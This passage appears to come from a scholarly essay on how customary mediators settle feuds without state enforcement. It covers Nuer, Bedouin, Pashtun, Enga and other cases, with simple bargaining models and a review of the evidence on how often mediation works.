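Evans-Pritchard thought the chief's threat of a curse was an expected part of the proceedings and not what really made people settle. The limits of the chief's influence support this view. If fear of the curse had made people settle, it should have worked on distant families as well as neighbours, but Evans-Pritchard was certain that no amount of pressure from a chief could quickly settle a feud between the larger sections of a tribe, if it could settle one at all.

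In the bargaining example from the discussion of compensation, the avengers from a distant section would take no less than 35 cattle, and the killer's side would pay no more than 25. A curse that the avengers feared as much as losing 10 cattle would have closed the gap. But a chief's ritual standing seldom reached beyond one section, so distant families may have feared curses in general without fearing his.

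Later evidence shows that Nuer take divine punishment very seriously, as did the people whose oral histories Pendle collected. Hutchinson and Pendle describe a prophetess, Nyachol, who became prominent in 2010, when Nuer believe the divinity Maani entered her. She will not accept a Nuer who has killed another Nuer until he has been purified and has paid cattle to the dead person's family, and she enforces this by threatening Maani's punishment. Local chiefs began sending her their difficult cases, and conflicts among the Nuer of her home region fell sharply.

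But thousands of armed young men also follow her, and she has blessed their raids on the Dinka. When the state governor ordered her arrest, the county commissioner did not carry it out. He was a Christian who did not believe in Maani, and he attributed her protection to her followers' readiness to fight. Nyachol's success therefore cannot show how far belief alone would bring people to settle. The leopard-skin chief of the 1930s had no such following, so if the curse did coerce people, it did so through belief alone.

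Mediators can also pressure people to settle without using a curse. New Lines Magazine's *Tribal Justice Persists Alongside Jordan's Law Courts* reports that a tribal reconciliation can shorten the sentence a Jordanian court gives the offender. A Jordanian lawyer and tribal mediator told ARIJ (2022), an Arab network of investigative journalists, that many elders and arbitrators force the victim's relatives to give up their legal rights and accept a lighter sentence. He thought this encouraged crime.

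The ritual makes such pressure hard to detect, because a family that wants justice but has run out of strength behaves like one that secretly wants peace. Both refuse, let the notables plead and then give way for their sake. The Nuer chief could mistake one kind of family for the other without much harm, because the kin could let him kill the ox and still pursue their feud. A Jordanian family can't refuse so easily, because it would have to go on living among the 200 guests it turned down.

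## Making a settlement hold without an enforcer

Once the two families have agreed and the mediator has gone home, either family can still cheat. The killer's kin can stop after handing over half the cattle, or the dead man's kin can take all the cattle and spear the killer anyway. In the earlier example of neighbouring villages, revenge was worth 30 cattle to the dead man's family after allowing for its costs, so the family did better by accepting 40. But revenge is still worth 30 cattle after the family has received the 40, so it would gain by taking revenge as well.

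### Fear, instalments and the value of peace

Evans-Pritchard thought the Nuer paid compensation because they feared violence from the injured family. That threat is itself coercion, and it does little for weak families. Many debts between hostile villages went unpaid for years, until perhaps someone in the next generation found a chance to steal the cattle owed.

Fear of revenge can also continue after the payment. Among the Nuer, the killer's kin were not safe until they had paid in full, and possibly not even then. Close kin of the two sides might refuse to eat together for a generation or two because, as they put it, a bone lay between them. They also avoided each other at dances, where an accidental knock could start a fight. If the killer's kin expect revenge whether or not they pay, they have no reason to pay.

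Paying in instalments gives both families something to lose. Suppose the dead man's kin value revenge at 30 cattle, and 20 of the 40 cattle they are owed are still to come. If they take revenge now, they lose those 20, so they gain only 10. The killer's kin know that the feud may resume if they stop paying. But the restraint on the dead man's kin weakens as the debt shrinks, and it ends when the last cow is paid. A debt paid over many years may therefore keep the peace better than one paid quickly.

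Whether the killer's family keeps paying depends on how much it values the years of peace ahead. Let *P* be the cost of what it owes, *b* the value of one year of peace, and *δ* (delta) the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the family multiplies anything that comes a year later. The factor is low if people are impatient or doubt that they will still be neighbours next year. If stopping payment would bring back the feud from next year on, the family does better to pay as long as

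*P* < *δb* + *δ*²*b* + *δ*³*b* + … = *δb*/(1 − *δ*).

If a year of peace between the neighbouring villages is worth 15 cattle to the killer's family and *δ* is 0.8, future peace is worth 0.8 × 15 / 0.2 = 60 cattle. The family stood to lose the same amount in the earlier example, so it will pay 40 cattle. The table compares this family with a family that may soon move away and a family from a distant section of the tribe.

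| Killer's family | Value of a year of peace | *δ* | Value of future peace | Pays 40 cattle at once? | Pays 10 now and 10 in each of the next three years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled neighbours | 15 | 0.8 | 60 | Yes | Yes (cost today: 30) |
| Neighbours who may move away | 15 | 0.7 | 35 | No | Yes (cost today: 25) |
| Distant section | 6.25 | 0.8 | 25 | No | No (cost today: 30) |

Instalments make the second family's promise believable, but partly by reducing its present value. If the dead man's family discounts the future in the same way, it values the four payments at only 25 cattle, less than the 30 it would accept. The two families would then have to agree on more cattle in total or a larger first payment.

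The condition also assumes that the feud really will resume if the payments stop, which is doubtful when the dead man's family is weak.

### Witnesses and oaths

By Pashtun reckoning, avengers who kill one man for one of their own dead owe nothing. But if they have already accepted payment for their relative's death, the new victim's relatives can demand compensation or revenge. In the example, the avengers would gain revenge worth 30 cattle and owe 40 for it. This deters them only if everyone knows they accepted the payment. Witnesses don't force anyone to keep the settlement, but they decide whom to help if the fighting starts again.

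Witnesses have influence only if the parties need their goodwill. *Triadic Legal Pluralism in North Sinai* (Revkin, 2014) describes courts that had litigants but no community behind them. After the Egyptian uprising of 2011 weakened the police, self-taught Islamic judges in North Sinai began to hear disputes for free, with the consent of both parties. They claimed to have taken over 75 per cent of the state courts' cases. The area's customary judges belonged to tribes, which could shame a man into complying. The new judges had no tribe, and many of the people who came to them lived in the small city of Arish and had no tribe either, so it was hard to put social pressure on the losing party. The judges relied on neighbourhood committees run by Salafis, members of an ultraconservative religious movement. The committees said they were unarmed, but one Salafi leader claimed that his group had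 formed an armed wing to enforce the judgments.

Bedouin courts rely heavily on oaths, according to The Jerusalem Post's review of Bailey's book, and fear of God and of a bad name usually keeps people honest. If a defendant's word carries little weight, or he would rather not swear, he can "buy" the oath by having a friend put up money to vouch for him. If he turns out to have lied, he must repay four times the price. If the price roughly equals what he would have lost by telling the truth, lying is profitable on average only when the chance of exposure is below one in four.

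The reviewer asks whether this produces honest testimony and notes that the book does not pursue the question. Similar doubts led Smith's Pashtun elders to avoid oaths. An oath to keep the peace is easier to check, because people can see whether a man who swore to leave his neighbour alone has attacked him.

### The Bedouin guarantor

The most common contract among the Sinai Bedouin whom Stewart studied involved three men. One made a promise to another, and the third guaranteed it by saying it was "in my face", meaning that he staked his honour on it. If the first man broke his promise, the second went to the guarantor, who had to make the first man keep it or fulfil it in his place.

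If the guarantor did neither, the injured man could "blacken" him. He might say in public "May God blacken" the guarantor's face, or put up a black flag where many people passed, such as near a well. Anyone who saw the flag would ask who had blackened whom, and the news spread. The guarantor could clear his name by doing what he had promised. If he thought the accusation was false, he could take the case to the *manshad*, the judge for offences against honour, who might award him money, a public retraction or white flags. If he did neither within a reasonable time, he lost his honour, and people treated him as a man of no value.

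A man may know nothing about the stranger who owes him camels, but he can insist on a guarantor whom he knows and can find. The guarantor has a strong reason to vouch only for people he can influence.

Bedouin ideas of honour also help settlements hold. Unlike the German aristocrat in Stewart's example, a Bedouin did not lose his honour by leaving an insult or a blow unanswered. He could lose it only by failing in one of a few special duties. Apart from those concerning female relatives, the most important in practice was keeping a guarantee. Since he could not lose his honour in a brawl, he could still pledge it as security for a promise.

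Stewart reports that men very rarely blackened one another. We would expect this if the threat worked, but it could also mean that people hesitated to ruin a neighbour. He had never heard of a man who was wrongly blackened and failed to get redress.

Blackening involves no force, though a guarantor may use some on the man he vouched for. The pledge is weakest when the debt is large, because a guarantor will pay only if his honour is worth more to him than the payment, and the compensation for a death may exceed what one man owns. Women cannot act as such guarantors because, by Bedouin reckoning, they do not have this kind of honour. The pledge also means little to people who do not share the custom, though the custom does extend beyond Sinai. The anthropologist Dresch describes how tribesmen in Yemen conclude truces "in the face", and how a man's face whitens or blackens with his conduct.

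European noblemen did something similar in the late Middle Ages. A borrower could pledge his honour in place of land, and if he defaulted, the lender could publish a defamatory letter, often with a crude picture. Stewart reproduces one from 1542. Duke Henry of Brunswick-Wolfenbüttel owed money, two noblemen had vouched for him, and five others had vouched for those two. In the picture, the lender attacks four of the five, showing one hanging and another broken on the wheel. Evidently neither the duke nor the first two guarantors had paid him, so adding more guarantors had not solved the problem.

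### Bonds, fines and burned houses

A bond replaces the guarantor's honour with something a third party can hold, such as the money or guns that Pashtun disputants deposit before a jirga. According to Ginsburg, the bond may even be a person, pledged to make sure the decision takes effect.

The usual weakness of a bond is that it is too small. One woman in Smith's study deposited 20,000 rupees, while the jirga in the Waziri killing awarded 300,000. A family would rather forfeit the first sum than pay the second. A larger bond is safer for the other party but harder to raise. It also gives the elders more to gain if a party refuses the settlement, since they often divide forfeited bonds among themselves. Programs that hold deposits for AI agents would face the same problem of size, but they need not profit from forfeits.

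A jirga can fine people or tell others to shun them, and in extreme cases it can expel a man from the village or have his house burned down. Usually, though, it only announces a remedy and leaves the parties to enforce it. When a jirga does use force, the elders depend on the armed men of the community to turn out. These men can easily burn the house of a man whose relatives have deserted him, but if a large clan stands by him, the attempt might start the very fight the jirga was supposed to prevent.

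Elders have reason to make decisions that people will support. Ginsburg points out that disputants can choose between the jirga, the village mullah and the *malik*, a local notable who deals with the government. If the elders keep issuing decisions that nobody will enforce, people will go elsewhere and the elders will lose standing.

| Device | What a cheat stands to lose | Who imposes the loss | Is it coercive? |
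|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of revenge or seizure | A kinsman's life, or cattle | The injured family | Yes |
| Instalments | Payments still to come, or safety from the feud | The other family | Withholding payment is not; resuming the feud is |
| Public witnesses | Neighbours' help and goodwill | Neighbours | No |
| Oath | God's favour and a good name | God, as people believe, and neighbours | Not by ordinary means |
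| Guarantor | Nothing directly; the guarantor risks his honour | The man who blackens the guarantor | No, unless the guarantor forces the promiser to perform |
| Bond | The deposit | Whoever holds it | Yes, with the owner's advance consent |
| Fine, expulsion or house-burning | Money or a home | The jirga's supporters | Yes |

In Jordan the state backs tribal settlements with its own force. Emad studied twelve Jordanian cases and compared them with some from Gaza, where the authorities cooperate less with tribal mediators. He attributes part of Jordan's success to a long period of stability and to the monarchy and the tribes needing each other's support, so he doubts that other countries could easily copy it.

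### Relatives on both sides

Some anthropologists argued that peace depends less on these devices than on who has married whom. Elizabeth Colson argued this in 1953, drawing on her work among the Plateau Tonga of what is now Zambia. The Tonga trace descent through mothers, so a man's children belong to a different kin group from his own. If his group begins a feud with his wife's, his wife and children belong to the opposing side. After a killing, people with ties to both groups pressed them to settle.

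Max Gluckman turned this into a general theory in 1955, drawing heavily on Evans-Pritchard's work on the Nuer. A man owes loyalty to his father's kin, but he also needs his in-laws, his neighbours and the men he herds with, who belong to different groups. His loyalties in one quarrel conflict with his loyalties in others, so some people on each side will lose by a feud and have the standing to say so. In the condition above, ties between the two groups raise *b*, the value of a year of peace. In a Nuer feud, relatives with such ties also helped the chief argue for accepting the cattle.

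Pashtuns sometimes create such ties on purpose. Ginsburg says they often prefer women to money as compensation because marriage binds the families together and makes further fighting less likely. In the Waziri case, the dead man's family also had to give a girl in marriage to the killer's family to show that it accepted the decision. The marriages tied the two families together but harmed girls who had taken no part in the quarrel.

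The theory predicts that societies whose communities intermarry a great deal should fight among themselves less. Grueter and White (2014) tested this in *On the emergence of large-scale human social integration*, using a standard sample of 186 mostly pre-industrial societies. They compared ratings of how often people married outside their own community with ratings of how often communities within the same society fought each other, allowing for missing data and for the tendency of related societies to resemble one another. Intermarriage did not predict how often communities fought. The effect of food trade between communities just missed statistical significance. The strongest predictor was the combination of war against outsiders and whether married couples lived with the husband's kin.

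Earlier findings on whether marriage between groups reduces fighting are mixed. Grueter and White cite a study of foraging peoples by Kelly, who found relatively little warfare where more than 60 per cent of marriages joined different communities. But Kang compared feuding in societies whose people marry outside the community with feuding in societies whose people marry within it, and found no support for the theory. Hayano found that marriages between groups did not pacify the Tauna Awa of New Guinea.

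These tests count against the simple claim that intermarriage prevents fighting. They are a weaker test of Colson's and Gluckman's claims, which were mostly about what happens after a killing. People who intermarry also see more of each other and have more to quarrel about, such as bridewealth. Among the Nuer, fights were most common within villages and between neighbouring ones, and people settled these feuds fastest. A society like that could have frequent fighting, frequent intermarriage and quick settlements at once. A better test would be whether, within one society, groups with more marriages between them settled killings sooner.

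Where couples live may matter more than how many marriages there are. If a bride moves to her husband's village, his brothers stay together and can fight as one group, while the person with divided loyalties is a woman the men may not consult. Grueter and White cite an earlier comparative study that found more aggression between local kin groups where couples lived with the husband's kin.

### The judge who only kept records

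Most of the devices above weaken among strangers who will never meet again and who, unlike neighbours and in-laws, do not know who has broken his word. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) shows that a judge without any force could have made honest trade possible among medieval merchants in those conditions.

One model treats each trade as a prisoner's dilemma. Two honest traders earn 1 each. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, and the partner takes a loss. If both cheat, both get nothing. When everyone knows how everyone else has behaved, traders can punish a cheat even if they have never dealt with him before. If cheating earns 2 and costs the victim 1, the threat of punishment keeps traders honest as long as they value the next trade at least half as much as the present one. But if traders know nothing about each other's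 past and never meet twice, each does best to cheat every time.

The judge fills the gap by keeping records. Each trade goes as follows:

1. Before trading, either merchant may pay the judge a fee to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him. Both merchants learn who has asked.
2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. A merchant who asked beforehand may complain to the judge, at a further cost.
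4. If one merchant cheated an honest partner, the judge orders him to pay damages.
5. The cheat may pay or refuse, and nobody can force him to pay.
6. If he refuses, the judge adds the unpaid judgment to his record.

Merchants deal honestly only if both of them have asked and neither has an unpaid judgment. Let *Q* be the fee for asking, *D* what it costs a cheat to pay the damages, and *G* what he gained by cheating. Honest trade can sustain itself if

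(1 − *Q*)*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *D* ≥ *G*,

and if the damages also cover the victim's cost of complaining. The left-hand side is the value of future trade, and it has the same form as the value of future peace in a feud. Damages must be large enough to make cheating unprofitable, but small enough that the cheat would rather pay them than lose his place in the market.

In the harshest of Milgrom and colleagues' examples, cheating earns 7 instead of 1, a gain of 6. The fee is one third, which leaves an honest trader two thirds per trade, and *δ* is 0.9, so future trade is worth 2/3 × 0.9/0.1 = 6. Damages that cost the cheat 6 cancel his gain, and he is just willing to pay them because future trade is worth the same amount to him. Half of what he pays is lost in the transfer, so the victim receives 3, which is what it cost him to complain. A smaller gain from cheating would leave some margin.

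Merchants have a reason to pay the fee and check a partner themselves rather than leave the checking to others, because only those who asked the judge may complain, and partners cheat anyone who did not ask. The judge only has to tell them whether a merchant has an unpaid judgment. Almendares (2025), reviewing the paper in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, contrasts this with Bitcoin, whose public ledger keeps every transaction, and considers a complete history "overkill" for this purpose. He also likes that a cheat can pay and start again with a clean record. The black flag by the Bedouin well conveys about as much, and a guarantor can likewise clear his name by doing what he promised.

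The judge himself may cheat. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who threatens to report an honest merchant as a defaulter unless he pays a bribe. If merchants expect anyone who pays once to face the same demand again, they will refuse to pay and skip the inquiry, and the judge loses his fee. This protection holds only when the temptation to cheat is moderate. With the numbers above, cheating earns 7, but the protection requires that it earn no more than about 6.3, so a merchant would do better to pay a small bribe, cheat his partner and never trade honestly again. Milgrom and colleagues thought it harder still to stop a judge from taking money to hide a real unpaid judgment, because both he and the defaulter gain.

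Milgrom and colleagues took their inspiration from the Champagne fairs in what is now northern France, the centre of European trade in the thirteenth century. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) challenged this account in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, finding that public authorities enforced the contracts there. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts. By the 1170s they had also appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could fine merchants, confiscate their goods and imprison them. Merchants could often choose between the count's courts, town courts and church courts, which gave each court a reason to judge fairly. Milgrom and colleagues also mention that the fairs locked up merchants caught cheating. Their mathematics still shows that a judge without force could work, but the fairs are not an example.

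The counts did rely on exclusion when the offenders were out of reach. After people from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed Italian merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242–3, the count threatened to ban every Piacenzan merchant unless the victims received compensation. When a toll-keeper in Artois imprisoned a merchant from Ypres in the 1280s, the wardens threatened to shut out the citizens of Artois. Like a Nuer feud, these threats fell on people who had done nothing wrong, which gave the offender's neighbours a reason to make him pay. But the threats came from a ruler who controlled entry to the fairs.

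## How often mediated settlement works

Evans-Pritchard did not count how many Nuer feuds ended with a payment of cattle and how many with another killing. Jordan's interior minister counted 305 stalled tribal cases, but that figure is of little use without the number that ended well. The researchers who have counted outcomes mostly studied other peoples and disputes less serious than murder, such as those over goats in a neighbour's sorghum or stolen pigs.

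### Quarrels among the Hamar and the Mentawai

The Hamar are herders and farmers in south-west Ethiopia. *Interpersonal conflicts and third-party mediation in a pastoralist society* (Garfield and Glowacki, 2023) describes one Hamar community of 84 households, two hours' walk from the nearest market town. The researchers asked adults about their own quarrels, other people's quarrels and quarrels they had helped to mediate. Eighty-one people described 160 conflicts. The most common cause, at 39 per cent, was livestock grazing in somebody's field.

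A third party had helped in 85 of the conflicts (53 per cent), and people said that 128 of all the conflicts (81 per cent) were over. A convenient test of whether two Hamar are on good terms again is whether they drink *bunno*, made from coffee shells, together. In 18 per cent of the conflicts with an answer on this point, the two people had broken off or avoided a friendly relationship.

After allowing for the cause, the severity and how the parties were related, Garfield and Glowacki's estimate implies that a mediator raised the odds of resolving a conflict about sevenfold. If 30 in 100 conflicts would go unresolved without a mediator, about 6 would with one. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 160 conflicts, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from twofold to 36-fold.

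An elder can get a herder to pay for trampled sorghum, but having a mediator made no detectable difference to whether the parties were friendly afterwards.

These findings rest on what people remembered and chose to report. More than half of the conflicts had happened in the previous six months, so the parties may since have settled some of the open ones. Other conflicts may have gone unreported because they ended within hours. The most common conflicts were also quite mild. Hamar men said that the most serious conflicts always need a mediator, but severe conflicts were less likely than moderate ones to be resolved.

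The Mentawai accounts that Fitouchi and Singh drew on come from 199 interviews with 95 people in 2017. Mediators took part in 108 (50 per cent) of the 217 cases where the interviews established whether one was involved. Garfield and Glowacki compare this with their own figure of 53 per cent and a figure of 56 per cent for the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, and suggest that third parties become involved in about half of the quarrels in such societies. The three studies collected their cases in quite different ways, so the close match may be partly luck.

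About three quarters of the Mentawai mediators who held no government post belonged to neither party's clan. A simulation suggests that this doesn't reflect a preference for neutral outsiders, because matching disputants from different clans with elders at random produced about the same share. Disputants from the same clan called somewhat fewer outsiders than expected by chance. People did favour age and ritual standing, calling on senior elders and shamans more often than on other men. They were also more likely to use a mediator when the offence was serious.

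Of 298 Mentawai offences, 51 (17 per cent) led to no payment. Some of these were failures, but in others the victim let the matter go. One man suspected that his great-uncle had stolen a pig from him and then sold it back. He asked only for a replacement. The old man offered to swear by a ritual that Mentawai believe kills liars. The younger man then dropped the claim, because his great-uncle was the only other member of their clan in the community and he did not want them to become strangers.

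In four cases an offender refused to pay, and each time the victim or the victim's immediate family seized his goods. In the 249 cases where the offender paid, no outsider demanded payment on the victim's behalf. The possibility of self-help therefore backed the Mentawai mediator, as it did the leopard-skin chief, although people rarely resorted to it.

### What the Enga pay after a hearing

What people hand over after a settlement is a better measure of whether it worked than memory. Wiessner (2020), in *The role of third parties in norm enforcement in customary courts*, tracked this for some cases among the Enga, about half a million people who grow sweet potatoes and keep pigs in the highlands of Papua New Guinea. Between 2008 and 2019 she gathered observations of 333 cases in three Enga village courts.

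The state created these courts but largely leaves them alone. A panel of five or more magistrates, most of them respected local leaders, sits in the open air while 30 to more than 200 people listen and join in. The magistrates apply custom and may order compensation of up to 1,000 kina, about US$330. They can also impose fines and jail sentences of up to six months, but in the 333 cases no magistrate called the police or recommended jail.

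Wiessner analysed 311 of the cases, which concerned marriage, property, land and assault. Both sides were satisfied with the decision in 173 of them, or 56 per cent. In a third of the cases one side was unhappy, usually because the complainant wanted more or the defendant wanted to pay less. The court did not follow up on payment unless someone complained, and only two people did. Only nine cases went on to a higher court.

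She then traced the payments in 42 cases:

| What the offender's side paid | Cases |
|---|---|
| More than the court ordered | 27 |
| Exactly what the court ordered | 2 |
| Less than the court ordered | 10 |
| A larger sum agreed outside the court | 3 |

Surprisingly, people paid more than they had to, and the extra money came largely from relatives and neighbours, who reconsidered the sum after the hearing. They weighed how the two families had treated each other, how much grief the offence had caused and what the offender could afford. After an assault, which could easily start a larger fight, nobody paid less than ordered, and the nine who paid more gave nearly twice as much on average. Distant relatives and people unrelated to the offender made up 39 per cent of the main helpers.

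Sometimes people gave money on the spot. When a woman sought a divorce from her young husband, who drank and neglected the family, a leader in the crowd told him that he too had lost his father early. The leader put down 160 kina for the wife, to give the husband another chance. People were less generous with those who kept offending, and in three of the 42 cases nobody helped.

Fear of the state may have played some part in this. Some helpers said they contributed partly to prevent the arrest of a member of the community. A magistrate's power to jail people may contribute to his success even if he never uses it.

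The 42 cases are about an eighth of the total, and Wiessner does not explain how she chose them. She also left murder and tribal fighting out of the analysis. Even so, in 46 per cent of the 333 cases, somebody had used violence before the parties came to court.

### The fall in Enga war deaths

Killings and clan wars go to a higher branch of the village courts, Operation Mekim Save, which dates from 1982. Its magistrates hear both sides in the open, over one or several sessions, until the sides agree on compensation, which has no upper limit. Wiessner and Pupu's 2012 *Science* article, *Toward peace*, drew on records of 501 recent wars and 129 customary court sessions. A war here means organised fighting between clans of several hundred people, which ends with a peace agreement.

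Between 1991 and 2010 these wars killed 4,816 people, about one per cent of the Enga. University of Utah's *How Tribal Courts Can End War* (2012), an account of the research from Wiessner's own university, gives the average number of deaths in each war:

| Period | Average deaths per war |
|---|---|
| Before colonial rule | 3.7 |
| 1991–1995 | 19 |
| 1996–2000 | 17 |
| 2001–2005 | 10 |
| 2006–2010 | 5 |

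In the early 1990s, 9 per cent of the wars killed more than 50 people. By 2006–2010 only 1 per cent did, and nearly three quarters killed no more than five. The number of wars kept rising until about 2009, so at first people were stopping wars earlier but were still as ready to start them.

It is hard to credit the courts alone for the peace, because they were already eight years old in 1990, when young men began fighting with shotguns and semi-automatic rifles, and they were in place throughout the worst years. One elder told Wiessner that when he tried to settle a conflict in the usual way, armed youths said to him, "Get out of here, old man." The courts regained their influence only after people had been driven off their land and were exhausted by war. Wiessner names this exhaustion as one of three causes of the peace, along with the courts and the churches. Live Science's *Old Traditions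 Ease Tribes' Modern Warfare* also credits the mobile phones and better vehicles that magistrates now had, which let them react sooner when trouble started.

This order of events fits the bargaining model. War had become so damaging that both sides would accept a wide range of settlements, and the courts then gave them a way to agree on one. We can't tell from these numbers how many wars the exhausted clans would have ended without the courts, because there was no similar province without courts to compare with.

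According to the University of Utah, 98 per cent of cases in the intertribal courts ended in a compensation order, a mediated settlement or an agreement to negotiate. Fitouchi and Singh cite the same research as showing that compensation followed 98 per cent of all offences. But the university's figure includes orders and agreements to negotiate, which may not have led to payment.

In 2012 Wiessner told Live Science that there were "almost no wars now". She and Pupu warned that the peace might not last, because the province had a growing number of discontented young men and rival claims to its natural resources. By 2020 she was again writing that guns had let youths steer wars, with more death and destruction, and that fighting broke out around national elections. In February 2024 an ambush in the Wapenamanda district of Enga killed dozens of men in one day, more than the average war of the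 early 1990s killed in total. That September clans fought over land near the Porgera gold mine, and at least 20 people died. The courts still existed and, as in the 1990s, could end a war when the fighters wanted to stop but could not keep armed young men from starting one.

### Who chooses a mediator

Evans-Pritchard put the wish to settle first among the conditions for a settlement. This complicates every count described so far, because people who want to settle are also the most likely to send for a mediator.

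Suppose a community has 100 disputes. In 60 of them both sides want peace, and in 40 at least one does not. Disputes between willing parties settle about 95 per cent of the time, and the others about 60 per cent, whether or not anybody mediates. Mediated disputes will still settle more often than unmediated ones, even though the mediator has no effect, because willing parties usually send for him and reluctant ones usually do not.

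| | Disputes | Settled with a mediator | Settled without a mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides want peace | 60 | 43 of 45 | 14 of 15 |
| At least one side does not | 40 | 5 of 8 | 19 of 32 |
| All disputes | 100 | 48 of 53 (91%) | 33 of 47 (70%) |

I chose the invented numbers to match the Hamar totals, with 53 disputes mediated and 81 settled.

Even so, the gap between 91 and 70 per cent would make a useless mediator look effective. It implies odds about four times better with a mediator, which is within the range of Garfield and Glowacki's estimate. They accounted for how severe each conflict was, but nobody recorded how much the parties wanted to end it.

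The bias can also make mediators look less effective than they are. The Mentawai sent for mediators more often when the offence was serious, and serious disputes may be harder to settle.

A randomised trial avoids both problems, because chance decides who gets help. Blattman, Hartman and Blair (2014) ran one in Liberia, where property disputes are widespread and state institutions are weak. They picked 86 of 246 towns at random to receive training in settling disputes by negotiation and mediation, and about 15 per cent of the adults in those towns took part. A year later, the trained towns had resolved more of their land disputes and had less violence than the others, and people who had not attended also benefited. However, the training also led to more punishment outside the law.

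Three years after the training, the trained towns still had fewer violent disputes. But while residents with political connections felt more secure in their land, those without them felt less secure.

This trial is the strongest evidence that outsiders can improve how people settle disputes without giving anyone new powers to enforce the result. But it tested a course for ordinary residents, many of whom would be disputants themselves, so it does not measure how much a particular elder or priest helps settle a particular quarrel. Most of the disputes were also about land, which the parties can divide.

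The Afghan estimates of 80 to 90 per cent are for the share of disputes taken to jirgas and shuras, and don't measure how many were settled permanently. The United States Institute of Peace's *Lessons Learned on Traditional Dispute Resolution in Afghanistan* cautions that the settlements may not last, because procedures vary and some elders have much more power to enforce decisions than others.

### Do outsiders mediate or punish?

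Evidence from the Mentawai and Enga suggests that outsiders make peace and leave punishment to the people who were wronged. Wiessner's explanation is that when a community punishes an offender, the victim gets nothing and everyone may lose a useful neighbour.

Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues report what looks like the opposite result in *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*. They searched a large archive of anthropological writing for passages about offences and sanctions in 60 mostly non-industrial societies. At least two people read each of 3,961 passages and recorded who, if anyone, punished the offender. In 94 per cent of the societies, they found at least two passages in which somebody other than the victim punished the offender. They found punishment by the victim in only 67 per cent.

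Much of the difference comes from how punishment is defined. Garfield and colleagues include any action that leaves an offender worse off, such as a beating, a fine, exclusion or public ridicule. Wiessner concluded that punishment by third parties was rare, but she did not count mockery or swearing by the crowd, which she found in 35 of her 311 hearings. By the broader definition, the crowd punished someone in about one hearing in nine.

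The definition of a third party differs too. In the Mentawai research, a victim's spouse and close relatives count as part of the injured side. Garfield and colleagues count everyone except the victim as a third party. By their definition, a Nuer who spears his brother's killer is a third party, and so is anyone else who punishes a murder, since the victim is dead. But the 94 per cent figure depends little on relatives, because 93 per cent of the societies with third-party punishment had cases in which the punisher acted for the community in general, and only 39 per cent had cases in which someone acted for kin.

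Garfield and colleagues have begun sorting the 1,176 passages that describe punishment on behalf of the community. So far they class about 38 per cent as punishment by institutions, such as courts that fine or expel people, and 27 per cent as punishment without institutions. The rest are unclear or mixed. A village court with the power to jail people would count as an institution, even if its magistrates spent most of their time arranging compensation.

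The 94 per cent is also a share of societies, while the Mentawai and Kiowa figures are shares of offences. Among the Kiowa the share was 6.6 per cent, which Fitouchi and Singh reasonably call rare. Now suppose that every society had this same low rate, and that an archive held 66 passages on each, the average in the 60-society study. If each passage described one offence picked at random, the chance of finding at least two cases of outside punishment in a given society would be

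1 − 0.934⁶⁶ − 66 × 0.066 × 0.934⁶⁵ ≈ 0.94.

About 94 per cent of the societies would have third-party punishment by this test, even though outsiders punished only one offence in fifteen. The exact match is a coincidence, since real passages are not random samples. Anthropologists are more likely to write about a public flogging than about a quarrel that two cousins settled over a drink, and the search looked for passages about sanctions. Both biases would raise the count further. Garfield and colleagues did not record mediation, so we cannot tell from their figures whether it was more common than third-party punishment.

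The archive still contains too many cases of punishment by uninvolved people to support some researchers' claim that it hardly exists in small societies without formal institutions. Among the Copper Inuit of the North American Arctic, the community's response to a homicide included choosing an avenger. The Mbuti of the Congo Basin ridiculed and shunned offenders, and occasionally beat them. The Ona of Tierra del Fuego executed dangerous men as an act of the whole community.

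These cases differ from most that outsiders mediated. The Mentawai sample is almost all private wrongs, such as theft and adultery, in which one family owes something to another. Outsiders have more reason to act when one person's conduct endangers everyone. The Turkana of Kenya punish men who desert a raiding party, and the Nuer, who mediated ordinary homicides, agreed to kill suspected ghouls.

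A study that counted both activities in the same way would be more useful than either set of figures. The closest is an earlier survey by Garfield, Syme and Hagen of what leaders do in 59 societies. It found leaders resolving conflicts in 78 per cent of the societies and punishing people in about half. The survey covered only leaders, and it too recorded whether a society had each practice, not how often people used it.

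Among the Enga, leaders mediated between families and clans in public until the two sides agreed on compensation. When a man was dangerous and kept offending, his own close family dealt with him, sometimes cutting his hamstrings so that he could not go far.

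## Where mediation fails and who bears the cost

A leopard-skin chief could persuade two Nuer families to settle a killing if they lived close together, were about equally strong and had cattle to pay with. Without these conditions, a killing often ended in an unpaid debt or another death. Even a successful settlement could put much of the burden on people who had no say in it, most often women and girls.

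### Distance

A Nuer tribe was divided into a few large sections, which Evans-Pritchard called primary. These were divided into secondary sections, then tertiary ones, and finally villages. Men of the same village fought with clubs, because a death from a spear could split the village. Men from different villages used spears, and every grown man on both sides joined in. The consequences of a death depended on how far apart the two sides were.

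| Where the dead man's people lived | Did custom require payment? | What usually happened |
|---|---|---|
| Same village | Yes | The killer's side often gave a cow at once, and the families settled soon after |
| Nearby village | Yes | A quick and lasting settlement |
| Another tertiary section | Yes | People tried to settle, but unsettled feuds piled up |
| Another secondary section | Yes | People felt less need to settle, and revenge usually meant a general fight |
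| Another primary section | Yes, in principle | Often no payment |
| Another tribe | No | War |

Evans-Pritchard gave no counts for any of these, so the table shows a pattern that Nuer described to him and that fitted what he saw.

Distance also weakened self-help, because the victim's relatives found it harder to gather allies against people who lived far away. When many men died in a fight between large sections, nobody avenged them or compensated their kin, who waited for the next fight. Evans-Pritchard thought this could eventually break a tribe in two.

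Unsettled killings also make the next one harder to settle. Suppose a group owes compensation for three deaths in another section, and peace with that section is worth 60 cattle to it. If it pays 40 cattle for one death, two other families will still want revenge, so the group is little safer. Paying for all three would cost 120 cattle, twice what peace is worth. A chief who dealt with one death at a time could not solve this. A meeting that covered all the deaths at once might, particularly if both sides had lost men and most of the payments cancelled out.

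### Weak and poor families

Neighbours also had unequal chances of compensation. Nuer told Evans-Pritchard that a man with a broken leg would receive the customary ten cattle if his kinsmen were strong enough to retaliate.

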